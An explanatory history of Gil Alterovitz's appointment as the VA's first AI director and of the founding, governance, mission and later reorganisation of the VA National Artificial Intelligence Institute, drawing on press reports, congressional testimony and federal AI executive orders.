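# Gil Alterovitz and the founding of the VA National Artificial Intelligence Institute

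## Why did VA appoint a director of artificial intelligence in 2019, and who was he?

Gil Alterovitz is an engineer and a researcher in biomedical informatics, the use of computing on medical and biological data. In July 2019 he became the first director of artificial intelligence (AI) at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces. His post was in the Office of Research and Development (ORD), which runs VA's medical research. Four months after his appointment, VA established a National Artificial Intelligence Institute under him.

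VA said it created the post because it held data that it wanted outside partners to work on. It also wanted someone to take stock of the AI projects under way in several parts of the department. At the same time, the White House was pressing federal agencies to do more AI research, and Alterovitz had helped with that effort before VA hired him.

### VA's research and its data

Mirkin, Richman and Horrom (2019) reported in *VA Research Currents*, the department's research magazine, on a speech that ORD's head, Rachel Ramoni, gave to congressional staff and veterans' groups in June 2019. Ramoni said that VA research was almost 95 years old and that its mission from the beginning had been to focus on "practical outcomes". The clinical priorities she named were suicide prevention, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), Gulf War illness, pain and opioid use, and traumatic brain injury.

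The AI software that hospitals were trying in 2019 learned to recognise patterns from large numbers of past cases, which VA had. Nextgov reported in *VA Appoints First-Ever Artificial Intelligence Director* that VA held data on more than 9 million veterans in its care. VA was also the country's largest integrated health care system, so one organisation ran the hospitals, clinics and records. Alterovitz estimated that the system added about a billion images a year, according to the public radio station WUSF (2020).

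The most unusual of VA's holdings was the Million Veteran Program, a research collection of genetic and health data from veterans who volunteer for it. By July 2019 it had more than 750,000 participants. The collection is valuable because it links each person's genes to their medical history. Mirkin and colleagues described a study of habitual alcohol use that drew on the genomes of 126,936 European American and 17,029 African American veterans and found five places on the genome that earlier work had not tied to the habit. Studies of that size need a quick way to identify who has which condition. For PTSD, researchers in the programme wrote an algorithm that uses diagnoses and symptoms in health records to sort patients into likely, possible and unlikely cases. Its results agreed well with those of people who read the charts by hand. Two weeks before Alterovitz's appointment, a subcommittee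 of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs held a hearing on the programme, listed in the record as *Beyond the Million Veterans Program* (2019).

VA also trains more doctors and nurses than any other organisation, according to Nextgov's *What Veterans Affairs Aims to Accomplish Through Its Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2019). A tool that VA adopts therefore reaches many clinicians who will go on to work elsewhere. Because VA both does research and treats patients, its findings can also reach patients quickly. Alterovitz emphasised this in an early interview, Nextgov's *How VA is Applying Artificial Intelligence to Proactively Solve Veterans’ Problems*, where he claimed that nowhere else in the country could research turn into clinical care so quickly. He didn't compare VA with other health systems, so the claim is best read as a reason for his enthusiasm.

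Alterovitz was more careful about the data themselves. "Any data will have biases, you just have to gauge it in proper ways," he said at a public event on 20 August 2019, which GovCIO Media covered in *VA Focuses on New AI Initiatives*. He pointed out that veterans differ from the general population. VA's patients are overwhelmingly male, so their records are a poor basis for research on ovarian cancer, for example. They also have far higher rates of brain injury and PTSD than the general population.

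### The AI that VA already had

VA was using AI before it appointed a director of AI. Gilbert's *VA appoints Dr. Gil Alterovitz as inaugural artificial intelligence (AI) Director* quotes VA's announcement, which lists shorter waiting times for appointments, suicide prevention, and the interpretation of cancer tests as applications.

The suicide-prevention programme is REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health – Veterans Enhanced Treatment). Its software scans medical records for signs of high suicide risk, so that VA staff can find the patients who most need attention without waiting for them to ask. Worthington (2024) still included the programme among VA's main AI work when testifying to the House for the department.

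The cancer work used Watson for Genomics, IBM software that analyses the genetic data of a patient's cancer (VA's announcement called Watson a "robot"). Fortune (2016) reported at the start of the partnership that VA hoped to treat 10,000 veterans with targeted cancer drugs over two years, almost thirty times the number then receiving them, which implies a starting point of only a few hundred people. VA was a natural customer for IBM because it treated about 3.5% of the country's cancer patients, more than any other single health care group. VA renewed the partnership two years later (Department of Veterans Affairs, *VA and IBM Watson Health Extend Partnership to Support Veterans With Cancer*, 2018).

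Much less is known publicly about the waiting-time tools. Becker's Hospital Review, in *VA appoints 1st director of AI, plans to expand AI research*, and Healthcare Innovation, in *VA Names First Director of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), both repeated VA's claim without naming a tool or giving a result. Fortune's 2016 article on Watson mentioned investigations that had found continuing manipulation of patient waiting times, which may be why VA put waiting times first on its list of applications.

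### The White House order and the research plan

On 11 February 2019 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) and so launched the American AI Initiative, a government-wide effort to keep the United States ahead in AI. The order has six objectives:

- sustained investment in AI research with outside partners
- better access to federal data, models and computing
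- fewer barriers to the use of AI
- technical standards that protect against attack and support public trust
- training for American AI researchers and users
- protection of the country's technological advantage from rivals

It imposes duties on two groups of agencies. The heavier duties apply to "implementing agencies", which the co-chairs of a White House committee on AI were to pick. Those that did or funded research had to consider AI a research priority when they drew up budgets from fiscal year 2020 onwards. Within 90 days of receiving each year's appropriations, they had to identify the programmes the priority applied to and estimate their spending on each. They also had to look for chances to collaborate with companies, universities and other outside bodies.

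A second set of duties applied to every agency, including VA, whether or not the committee picked it. Agency heads had to review their data and models for ways to give outside AI researchers more access, and improve their inventories so that researchers could find what existed. They also had to protect privacy and confidentiality, and identify barriers to access, including data in formats that machines could not easily read. This was hard for VA, which holds millions of medical records, because the records most useful to outside researchers are also the ones that most need protection.

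The order gave VA a reason to organise its AI work but let the department decide how. It does not mention VA or require any agency to appoint an AI director, and its implementation is subject to the availability of funds. At the end of the year, VA announced that its new institute would build on the American AI Initiative and on the research plan that followed the order.

That plan was *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), from the National Science & Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies. It appeared on 21 June, less than three weeks before Alterovitz's appointment. It updates a 2016 plan and covers only research and development, not rules for the use of AI. It leaves specific research agendas to the agencies. Four of its eight strategies are closely relevant to VA.

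Strategy 5 calls for shared datasets for training and testing AI. One example already in progress was the VA Data Commons, which was to become the world's largest dataset linking medical records to genomes, with tools for machine learning and guided by veterans' preferences. Strategy 8, on partnerships between government and outside organizations, was new in 2019. The council had asked the public in September 2018 how to revise the old plan, and many of the nearly 50 responses urged the government to work more with the private sector, where AI was advancing fast. Strategy 4 concerns safety and trust. It uses medicine to show why opaque software is a problem, since doctors need explanations to justify a diagnosis or treatment. Strategy 7 addresses the shortage of AI researchers, whom a government hospital system must compete with technology companies to hire.

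Nextgov described Alterovitz as a core writer of the plan, and a biography on GovExec's site calls him one of its core authors. The plan credits AI researchers and research administrators from across the government collectively, so it does not show which parts he wrote. The new strategy on partnerships, however, matches what he set out to do at VA.

### Alterovitz's career before VA

Alterovitz has degrees in electrical, biomedical and computer engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon University, according to VA's announcement. His doctorate, in electrical and biomedical engineering, is from MIT, according to a conference biography on Sched. He became a professor at Harvard Medical School and a member of the Computational Health Informatics Program at Boston Children's Hospital, and he directed a laboratory for biomedical cybernetics. By 2019 he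 had more than 50 publications and three books. He described his main interest to VA as "bridging engineering and medicine". Healthcare Innovation wrote that he was "formerly" a professor at Harvard, but VA's announcement and the GovExec biography present the professorship as current, so he seems to have kept it when he joined the department.

Alterovitz's best-known work before 2019 was on standards for genetic data. Laboratories reported genetic test results in many different forms, and a result is of little use to a hospital whose computers cannot read it. Alterovitz co-chaired the clinical genomics group of HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health data. The group extended HL7's main modern standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), to cover genetic findings. He then led Sync for Genes, a federally funded project to put the extended standard to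 use. A laboratory would send its findings in the common format, any hospital system that followed the standard could display them with the rest of the patient's record, and the patient could pass them on to researchers. Sync for Genes complemented an earlier project, Sync for Science, which did the same for ordinary health records. Healthcare Innovation recalled that Alterovitz promised at a 2016 conference that Sync for Genes would complete the "Ring of FHIR". Health Data Management, in *VA creates National Artificial Intelligence Institute to advance R&D*, counted Sync for Genes among his most prominent projects.

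He had also worked for the government before. Nextgov reported that his LinkedIn profile listed him as a member of the Obama administration's Precision Medicine Task Force. In 2017 he became a Presidential Innovation Fellow, part of a programme that brings outside technologists into federal agencies for a limited term, and worked at the Department of Health and Human Services. There he co-led the Health Tech Sprint in the autumn of 2018, in which several organisations spent 14 weeks building apps and other digital tools from federal agencies' open databases, some of which used AI. In 2019 he won a Federal 100 award, a prize for people in government technology, for his fellowship work on "getting government ready for AI".

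In Alterovitz, VA hired an academic engineer who had experience making health data usable by others and attracting outside teams to work with it. The accounts of his career mention no earlier job managing a hospital system.

### The appointment and the first weeks

VA announced the appointment on Wednesday 10 July 2019. iHeart's *VA Taps Its Inaugural AI Director* (2019) dates the announcement to 11 July, but Becker's gives 10 July, and Nextgov and ExecutiveGov's *Harvard Medical School Professor Gil Alterovitz Named VA’s First AI Director* put it on that Wednesday.

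The department wanted Alterovitz to expand the use of AI in care and research. He was to make more use of the data VA already held, connect VA with AI specialists in universities and companies, and survey the AI projects under way in its offices. He had already begun a "sprint", modelled on the health department's, in which outside organisations would build tools on small amounts of data in VA's format and later apply them to larger sets. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, also focused its report on this search for partners.

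Alterovitz said in VA's announcement that "AI is really the only way to move forward" in cutting costs and improving care. Press reports of the appointment repeated this very strong claim without any estimate of savings. Rowe reported more practical details from the same interview in *VA adds director to build AI-enhanced care programs for veterans*. Alterovitz thought VA first needed computer systems that could handle growing volumes of health data and share them securely with outside experts. He planned to work on this with Scott DuVall, the head of the VA Informatics and Computing Infrastructure (VINCI), and they meant to use data collections including the Million Veteran Program. He saw cancer imaging as an early way to benefit patients, since software could help doctors find tumours on scans sooner and predict which of them would spread.

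About a month into the job, Alterovitz told Nextgov that he was making an inventory of VA's AI projects and other innovation work. He hoped to coordinate them so that people in all of the department's research areas could benefit. He was also drawing up a roadmap with colleagues and looking for ways to build a team. He wanted VA to become "the go-to place for veterans through AI research and development", and to anticipate veterans' needs before they became urgent. As an example, he cited a new study by VA and the company DeepMind on predicting kidney injury early. He said that staff at a couple of other agencies had emailed him the previous weekend to ask what a person in his post could do, because they wanted to create a similar one.

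At the August event he said VA would need its own experts in the different branches of AI, and he wanted them to work alongside doctors, designers and application developers. "You don't have an isolated researcher," he said. One source of recruits was the Big Data Scientist Training Enhancement Program, through which VA already brought in academics and technical specialists to work on its data. He also warned that the department's computing would need broad changes before it could support the analyses he had in mind. Neither the August report nor the earlier interview gives a budget for this work or says how many people he expected to hire.

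## How was the institute set up, staffed and placed within VA?

By the end of 2019, two VA offices, one responsible for research and the other for outside partnerships, had jointly set up the National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII), with Alterovitz as its director. The institute could advise the whole department on AI, but other bodies made most of the decisions. By 2025 it had a new leader and had moved to a different part of VA.

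### When it began

*Advancing AI Through Collaborative Sprints at VA*, trade-press coverage of a talk by Alterovitz from GovCIO Media & Research, gives the earliest date. It dates VA's "nascent AI department" to May 2019, two months before his appointment. VA itself gave a later date, announcing on 5 December that it had established the institute in November, to mark National Veterans and Military Families Month. Soon afterwards, Alterovitz told Nextgov that the institute had been several months in the making.

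These dates are compatible if VA began planning in May, appointed a director in July and created the institute in November. But GovCIO didn't explain what the "AI department" of May consisted of, and in August Alterovitz was still looking for ways to build a team, so November is the safer date for the institute itself. VA may have chosen November partly for publicity, since it tied the date to a commemorative month.

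### The two parent offices

The institute's parent offices were ORD, where Alterovitz already worked, and the Center for Strategic Partnerships, a unit in the VA Secretary's office that arranges work with outside organisations. VA did not publish how the two offices divided the work. Alterovitz came closest to explaining the arrangement in the FedHealthIT interview *A Look at the new National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII)*. He said that companies working on AI had often struggled to get the data they needed, and that VA wanted its own experts who could work with them. Those experts would know the data well enough to pick out small subsets for outsiders to use while the rest stayed private.

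Outside companies usually worked with VA through a cooperative research agreement, a contract under which a federal agency and an outside body do research together. Alterovitz said that these agreements took so long that few companies attempted them. Agreements for small datasets were much easier to make, and several companies could work on the same data at once. This plan needed both parent offices, ORD for its knowledge of the data and the research, and the Center for Strategic Partnerships for its skill in working with outsiders.

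Neither parent office ran VA's hospitals or computer systems, so a tool from the institute's work would need the cooperation of other parts of the department to reach patients.

### Who founded it

Alterovitz was the institute's founding director and the only member VA named in its announcement. But MeriTalk, reporting on a meeting in February 2020, gave the title "NAII Founder" to another speaker, Nevin Taylor. Taylor was a senior Air Force officer with 35 years of service and, like Alterovitz, had been a Presidential Innovation Fellow. His biography on the website of ACT-IAC, an association of government technology officials and companies, calls him "one of the founders" of the institute and a founder of AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm. It also lists "Strategist of the NAII" among his past jobs.

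The biography is promotional, but it gives Taylor only a share of the credit, so it does not conflict with Alterovitz's role. Charles Worthington, VA's chief technology officer, also spread the credit when he later told a House subcommittee, in February 2024, that "Dr. Alterovitz and his colleagues in VHA" had pioneered the institute. VHA is the Veterans Health Administration, which runs VA's hospitals and clinics. The testimony is in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2025). Most likely, Alterovitz led the institute and Taylor helped to plan it. None of these accounts identifies who first proposed the institute.

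In *Integrated Research Architecture for VA's Office of Research and Development*, a case study on its website, the contractor TITAN-AUXO writes that it "stood-up" the institute. It lists its services as programme management, strategic planning, communications and event support. Much of the detail concerns the first of the institute's AI summits, which attracted 500 registrants, more than 70 speakers and more than 20 exhibitors. The firm designed the summit's logo, wrote its press release and ran the survey afterwards. It does not claim to have chosen the institute's research or built any AI.

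TITAN-AUXO wrote the case study at least two and a half years after the founding, since it describes work on the PACT Act, a 2022 law on veterans' exposure to toxic substances. The case study gives no contract value or dates. "Stood up" probably means the firm supplied much of the administrative help a new office needs, a more modest role than the phrase suggests.

### Money and staff

No budget figure, headcount or contract record for the institute's first years appears to be public. After speaking to Alterovitz in December 2019, Nextgov reported that the institute would receive "some federal funding" but gave no amount. Later sources give only indirect evidence of its size. In January 2024 Alterovitz told another House subcommittee that his group took part in 15 to 20 projects (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA*, 2025). In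 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* described the institute's staff as a "small" team. Any count of federal employees would leave out contractors such as TITAN-AUXO's staff.

How the institute could spend its money mattered as well as how much it had. Congress funds VA through separate appropriations, such as those for medical research, medical care and information technology, and an agency generally cannot spend money from one on another's purposes. An AI project can easily fall under all three, since researchers develop the tool, clinicians use it and the IT office connects it to medical records. Alterovitz said in February 2020 that the institute was working across parts of VA with different categories of appropriation, MeriTalk reported. VA still faced the problem in July 2021, when it promised in its *Artificial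 Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021) to set aside appropriations for projects that crossed disciplines.

### The difficulties of the first months

Alterovitz described the institute's problems frankly on 18 February 2020, at the ACT-IAC meeting where Taylor also spoke. He began with hiring, and said that finding, attracting and retaining AI specialists were "long-standing challenges", partly because VA had to compete with company salaries.

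VA found it hard both to share data with outsiders and to bring their software and models into VA. Sending data out required agreements on sharing, privacy and security, which were especially hard to reach when the data could identify patients. The difficulty of bringing tools in limited what small datasets could achieve, because a company that had built a tool on one still had to get it into VA's systems.

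The third difficulty was scaling. MeriTalk called this a problem of "interagency scalability", but the remarks it quoted were about boundaries within VA. AI projects needed people from several disciplines, and Alterovitz said the institute was looking at how to bring them together. Taylor added that VA needed to organise its data better because AI depends on it.

Later testimony supports much of this account. When the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs returned to the subject in September 2025, in *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Worthington said that recruiting and retaining AI talent "remains difficult". Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, testified that VA had also reported trouble getting funding and technical resources for generative AI, which produces text and images. Representative Morgan Luttrell complained that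 VA's 172 facilities were "172 different silos". VA had an interest in telling Congress that it needed more money, but Luttrell's criticism did not serve that interest and matches what Alterovitz said about scaling.

### The 2021 strategy and the institute's authority

VA published its first AI strategy in July 2021. On its website in 2022, the VA Office of Research and Development claimed that the institute had led the strategy's development and coordinated more than 20 VA offices. It added that VA was one of the first five federal agencies with an official AI strategy. FedScoop's profile *Dr. Gil Alterovitz* credits him personally with bringing the offices together.

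The strategy credits a different body, the VA-wide AI Task Force, and names the institute only in its last sentence, as the point of contact for questions. Both accounts may be true, because the institute could have organised the task force's work. The strategy does not list the task force's members or chair, so it does not show whether the institute led.

VA made an AI Executive Steering Group, which did not yet exist, responsible for carrying out the strategy. The department's Data Governance Council was to set up the group and define its role, in consultation with the task force. The institute had no stated part in execution, even though several of the strategy's aims addressed complaints Alterovitz had made in 2020. VA planned to recruit AI professionals, find new ways of writing research agreements with outsiders, and create a way to spread successful pilots across the department. One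 of VA's measures of success was the number of cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) it signed each year.

The strategy listed such measures for each of its four goals but set no numerical targets. In February 2024 Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, who chaired the House health subcommittee, said it was difficult to find out how, and how well, VA was carrying out the strategy, and asked whether VA would publish performance indicators. Worthington replied that this would be "a great idea". VA had already chosen indicators in 2021, but Congress did not have the results.

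The institute also was not responsible for approving individual AI projects. In January 2024 Representative Matthew Rosendale, who chaired the technology subcommittee, listed VA's AI bodies, said many seemed like "talking shops", and asked who made the final decision. Worthington answered that the Data Governance Council had been reviewing AI uses, drawing on assessments by the institute's staff. A new committee, led by Worthington and the deputy secretary, was about to take over. Any system that handled veterans' data also needed the same technical approval as other VA software. When Rosendale asked whether anyone had ever rejected a proposed use of AI, Worthington did not have an example ready.

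The institute had more influence over VA's standards for judging AI. It launched the department's framework for trustworthy AI in July 2023. Its staff used the framework to assess whether each project was consistent with federal principles, but other people decided what to do with the assessments.

### Staff in the medical centres

By 2022, according to the Office of Research and Development, the institute was placing staff with AI experience in medical centres and offices around the country. It was still a joint initiative of its two original parent offices. The medical centres gave the institute direct contact with clinicians, which neither parent office could easily provide from headquarters. In GovCIO Media & Research's podcast *An Inside Look at VA's National AI Network*, Alterovitz described the resulting network, which joins local research into a wider collaboration. In February 2024,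 Worthington described the institute to Congress as a collaboration among "field-based AI centers" where data scientists and clinicians worked together.

In January 2024, Alterovitz told Congress that the institute was testing AI oversight committees at four medical centres. In a presentation that April, *AI in Health Care at the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA)*, he explained that these committees check AI that enters a hospital through a purchase or a local improvement project (Alterovitz, 2024). He reported that the network was growing but did not give the number of sites or staff.

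One of Alterovitz's first aims in 2019 was to coordinate scattered AI work, but four pilot committees could not do that across a system of VA's size. Miller-Meeks said in February 2024 that her subcommittee had heard VHA's AI work was fragmented, with regional hospital networks sometimes duplicating projects VHA was already pursuing.

### A change of leader and of home

While he ran the institute, Alterovitz also became a chief AI officer, although sources disagree about whether he held that post for all of VA or only for VHA. Slides for a July 2023 panel list him as "Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, VA" (Alterovitz, 2023). By January 2024 he was chief AI officer of VHA only, and Worthington held the department-wide post, in the Office of Information and Technology. Worthington told Congress in September 2025 that he had been chief AI officer for about two years, so he probably took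 over the wider role soon after Alterovitz's panel. The slides may also have given Alterovitz's title loosely.

Alterovitz still held both of his posts when he gave a presentation on AI in health care on 11 April 2024. Evan Carey succeeded him as acting director later that year. Carey is a biostatistician who first worked with VA in Denver in 2012. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Evan Carey, PhD*, a biography supplied to Congress, lists him as deputy director for the AI Network from 2023 to 2024 and acting director from 2024. It gives neither the month of the change nor a reason for it, and VA does not appear to have explained publicly why Alterovitz left the directorship. Carey was still acting director when he appeared beside Worthington at the September 2025 hearing.

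By then the institute belonged to VHA's Digital Health Office, a new office whose responsibilities include AI, telehealth, wearable devices and health records. The Veterans Health Administration's *VA's Digital Health Office* profiles five leaders, four of them in acting roles. The move took the institute out of the research office where it had started and brought it closer to the people who run VA's digital services. The institute stayed within VHA, which Worthington testified accounted for 82% of the department's listed AI uses.

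After the institute moved, it was still unsettled who was in charge of AI in VA's hospitals. The Office of Inspector General found that the institute and the chief AI officer's team had coordinated VA's health care AI in 2025 "without a formalized governance relationship". Both teams offered staff training, advice on writing instructions for chatbots and online discussion groups. The institute's group had 4,835 active users over 90 days, compared with 10,997 in the chief AI officer's group. VHA offices and hospitals could consult the two teams before building or buying AI, but did not need formal approval from either. The inspectors also found that neither team had coordinated with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced chatbots for clinical work.

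In January 2026, while the inspection was still under way, VHA announced a working group on AI in health care, co-chaired by the institute and the chief AI officer's team. The group's tasks include writing rules for the clinical use of chatbots, with a target date of April 2027. This gives the institute a clearer role in governing AI than it had under the 2021 strategy, but its place within VA may change again. VA has announced that it will reorganise VHA to remove duplicate layers of management, and it expects this to take 18 to 24 months.

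## What did VA and Alterovitz say the institute was for?

VA set up the institute to do AI research that would improve veterans' health, and to contribute to national AI policy and to partnerships with outside organisations. By 2023 its stated aim was to be a global leader in "trustworthy" AI, by which VA means AI that is lawful, accurate, understandable, fair and protective of privacy. Alterovitz thought people would adopt AI only if they could trust it, so in his account making AI trustworthy served the original aim of improving veterans' health.

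### How the mission changed

When the Department of Veterans Affairs announced the launch in December 2019, it said the institute's purpose was "advancing the health and well-being of Veterans". Veterans, federal agencies, companies, nonprofits and universities would advise on which research mattered most. According to its first web page, whose text survives in GovForum's *VA launches National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII)*, the institute would also build up VA's own capacity for AI research, and design and collaborate on large research projects, partnerships and "national AI policy".

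White House bodies wrote the national plans of the period, and the institute could at most contribute to them, as Alterovitz had done before he joined VA. VA's wording allows a broader reading, and MeriTalk's *VA Launches National AI Institute* took it to mean that the institute would draft national policy.

The page changed little in its first two years. An archived copy from January 2022, VA's *National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII)*, adds "implementation" to the research and development that VA was "uniquely positioned" to advance. VA replaced this page between late May and early July 2022. On the new page, the VA Office of Research and Development called the institute VA's "preeminent organization" for AI.

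Alterovitz presented separate vision and mission statements in *Precision Oncology in Veterans Affairs Medical Centers* in March 2023 (Alterovitz, 2023) and used the same wording at a panel that July (Alterovitz, 2023).

| | December 2019 | Mid-2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Build AI research capacity in VA | Be VA's leading AI organisation | Be a global leader in trustworthy AI |
| Who benefits | Veterans, their families, survivors and caregivers, and the public | Veterans | Veterans, their families "and beyond" |
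| Policy role | National AI policy | AI policy at VA | Policy, with no stated scope |
| Trustworthy AI | Not mentioned | A commitment | First in the vision statement |

The 2022 wording was generous about the institute's rank, since other VA bodies made most of the decisions about AI. The 2023 mission statement went further and applied "preeminent" to VA as a whole, "with impact on a global scale". Neither version included a way to measure success. The tone has since become more modest. MeriTalk reported that Evan Carey, Alterovitz's successor, wanted the institute to focus on products that bring veterans measurable improvements.

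### The public case in 2019 and 2020

In the launch announcement, Secretary Robert Wilkie said VA had "a unique opportunity to be a leader" in AI. He predicted that the institute would improve health outcomes for "our nation's heroes" but named no disease, target or date.

Nearly all the evidence VA offered was about the department, not the institute. VA cited the size of its health system, the genetic data in the Million Veteran Program and its role in training doctors and nurses. The AI applications it listed, such as finding patients at high risk of suicide, were in use before the institute existed. All this made VA a good home for an AI institute. Alterovitz was still citing VA's assets in 2023, when his slides on the reasons for doing AI at VA listed 9.1 million patients, 800,000 genetic samples and 10 billion medical images.

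VA was inconsistent about one of these assets, its role in training clinicians. In 2019 it claimed that nearly three-quarters of US doctors received training at VA. It referred only to "many" doctors on the 2022 page, and to a majority of doctors and nurses in the 2023 slides.

Nextgov reported in December 2019 that one of the new institute's first tasks was to survey how VA's researchers already used AI.

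Alterovitz himself emphasized foresight. "Instead of reacting, we can really anticipate their needs," he told Nextgov in August 2019. His example was the kidney study with DeepMind. Doctors often notice acute kidney injury only after the damage is done. The researchers applied machine learning to the records of more than 700,000 patients from over 100 VA sites. Their model identified more than 90% of the most severe cases 48 hours sooner than usual care, which could give doctors time to prevent lasting harm. The researchers published the study months before VA founded the institute.

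To anticipate veterans' needs, the institute also had to learn their priorities. Alterovitz told Defense Media Network in 2020 that it was still doing this with the help of a board of veterans. In a March 2020 interview with FedHealthIT, he said AI suited work in which a person has to combine a lot of information quickly, or from more sources than anyone can remember. Software could summarise the information and give reasons for its conclusions. He also wanted the institute to be a hub that helped VA's existing AI projects grow.

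The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the initiative's first annual report, names the institute once, as one of three examples of offices that agencies were setting up to coordinate their AI work. It describes the other two, the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Energy Department's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office, more fully elsewhere. Defense Media Network overstated this recognition when it wrote that the report cited the institute as an early national success.

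The same report praises VA's work with the Energy Department on health and genetic data, which covered suicide prevention, cancer and heart disease, but doesn't connect that work with the institute. It also mentions plans for "National AI Research Institutes" in collaboration with VA and other departments. Despite the similar name, those belonged to a separate National Science Foundation programme.

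### Alterovitz on AI growing "beyond our capabilities"

Alterovitz spoke about AI at an ACT-IAC forum in Washington on 22 January 2020. Nextgov's *VA’s Artificial Intelligence Director Details AI Institute’s Early Efforts* reports his remarks, partly in his own words and partly in the reporter's paraphrase.

He said that "human intelligence at some point will intersect with artificial intelligence", and that this made it "a really special time for us to learn about it". The reporter paraphrased him as saying that, in specific areas, this point was getting closer by the day. Once they intersect, he said, AI "will soon exponentially continue to grow beyond our capabilities", and people will "have a short time to realize how quickly things change".

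He spoke of a short time to *realise* what was happening. The idea of adjusting to it comes from the reporter, who wrote that the institute's initiatives would help VA and others "adjust and prepare". The quotations don't give a date for the crossover or mention a specific danger. If the paraphrase is accurate, he was thinking of AI overtaking people in particular areas, at least at first.

At the forum he described a programme to adopt AI faster. He complained that the agreement to share data for the kidney study had taken about two years. The institute wanted to shorten such negotiations and to write policies that "enable AI to be used". The article doesn't discuss how to control systems that outperform people. MeriTalk and GovCIO Media & Research also reported on his talk, including what he said about data sharing and the difficulty of scaling AI. Neither mentioned the remarks, which seem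 to have been a preface to the talk and not the basis of the institute's plans.

Alterovitz was more measured at a seminar in August 2021. According to GovCIO Media's *VA’s Road to Trustworthy AI with Transparency, Standards*, he said that AI was becoming more efficient than people in some areas but that people were still better in many others. He called this an "inflection point" and said that "decisions we make now will have a big influence on the future".

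### The executive order on trustworthy AI

Between those two speeches, trustworthy AI became federal policy. On 3 December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which sets nine principles for civilian agencies. As the text in the Federal Register (2020) explains them, an agency's AI must be:

- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful, with benefits that significantly outweigh the risks
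- accurate and reliable in the uses it was trained for
- secure against attack and manipulation
- understandable to experts and users
- traceable, with documentation and clear human responsibilities
- regularly tested, with a way to switch it off
- transparent to Congress and the public
- accountable, with safeguards, audits and staff training

Agencies had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and fix or retire any that broke the principles. The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* presented the order as a way to speed up adoption and win public trust. The order also required the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, through which Alterovitz had come to the health department, to create a track for AI specialists.

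The order exempts AI research and development, although its principles "should inform" research aimed at future government use. The institute was then part of VA's research office, so much of its own work was exempt, but the tools VA used in its hospitals were not.

### The 2021 ethics paper

Six months after the order, *Ethical Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Makridis, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) discussed how VA could apply it. Alterovitz was one of the paper's four authors, whose listed affiliations include the institute and VA's research office. The paper is a commentary and does not test any AI system.

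The authors start from the three principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of ethics for research on people. They take respect for persons to mean protecting autonomy and privacy, and beneficence to mean seeking the greatest net benefit while guarding against harm. Justice means sharing the benefits fairly, which they say implies that data collected from individuals must be used to help those individuals. That is a demanding standard for VA, because a company that builds a product on veterans' records would have to show that veterans gain from it.

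From the executive order the authors take the three principles they consider most relevant to veterans' health. The first is that AI should be purposeful, with benefits that clearly exceed its risks. Most of their examples are proposals:

- Software could combine veterans' combat records with their skills and preferences to suggest civilian jobs.
- It could draw on biological data and medical records to give personal advice on staying healthy.
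- Wearable devices could monitor veterans in rural areas, who often live far from a clinic.

The authors warn that a breach of privacy would damage trust, and that software can repeat the biases in its training data.

The second principle is accuracy, and the authors' example is VA's data: more than two petabytes of records, plus the Million Veteran Program. The third is that people should be able to understand how AI reaches its results. The authors contrast decision trees, which are fairly easy to follow, with deep neural networks, which are not. They expect explainable software to win the trust of VA's clinicians and patients, but they describe no VA system that meets this standard. Their closest VA example is the department's existing ethical principles for using veterans' data.

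The paper's quotations from the order do not match the signed text, possibly because they come from an earlier draft. The accuracy principle, as quoted, says AI must operate in "well-defined domains". The signed order is more specific and requires agencies to keep to the uses for which the AI was trained.

The argument is weakest on whom VA's data represent. Makridis and colleagues write that, because the data come from centres across the country, they should "in principle" capture the full diversity of veterans. In the next paragraph they estimate from census data that there are about 18 million veterans, of whom VA covers roughly 9 million. The data therefore leave out about half of all veterans, and the authors acknowledge that homeless veterans may be among them.

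A bigger database does not solve this problem if the half of veterans VA doesn't cover differ from the half it does. Suppose a condition affected 20% of the veterans VA covers and 10% of the rest. The true rate among all veterans would be 15%, but VA's records would show 20% no matter how many of its patients they included.

How much this matters depends on the tool. Software that predicts kidney injury in VA hospitals needs to work for VA's patients, and data from many VA centres help with that. A job-matching service for everyone who leaves the armed forces would also need to work for the half of veterans VA doesn't cover. The authors agree that the data must be representative and warn that gaps in medical records can also cause bias. They do not explain how VA would reach or account for the veterans it doesn't cover.

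### Innovation, safety and trust

At the August 2021 seminar, Alterovitz also said that trustworthy AI must be not only ethical but also free of potential biases and protective of privacy. He pointed out that a correctly programmed and fully transparent model can still give biased results if its training data are flawed. He called trustworthy AI "one of the waystations" on the road to adoption.

Alterovitz took the same position in October 2021, when VA publicised its new AI strategy. "VA understands the significance of creating a balance between innovation, safety and trust," he said. To achieve that balance, he proposed training VA's leaders, practitioners and users to work with AI ethically and legally. He did not discuss what VA should do when a useful tool was also risky, or who would decide.

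Alterovitz's July 2023 slides set out the institute's own six-part framework. AI should have a clear purpose, work well without causing harm, and keep data private and secure. It should also treat people fairly and let them see how it reaches its results, and someone should monitor it and answer for it. Most of this follows the 2020 order, but the framework adds a heading for fairness, which is not among the order's nine, and the slides list two later orders on racial equity among its sources. By April 2024 Alterovitz was applying these ideas to medical research. Review committees would ask specific questions about AI and data to protect the people being studied, and patients giving consent would receive "model cards", short descriptions of the AI involved.

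## What did the institute do first, and what came of it?

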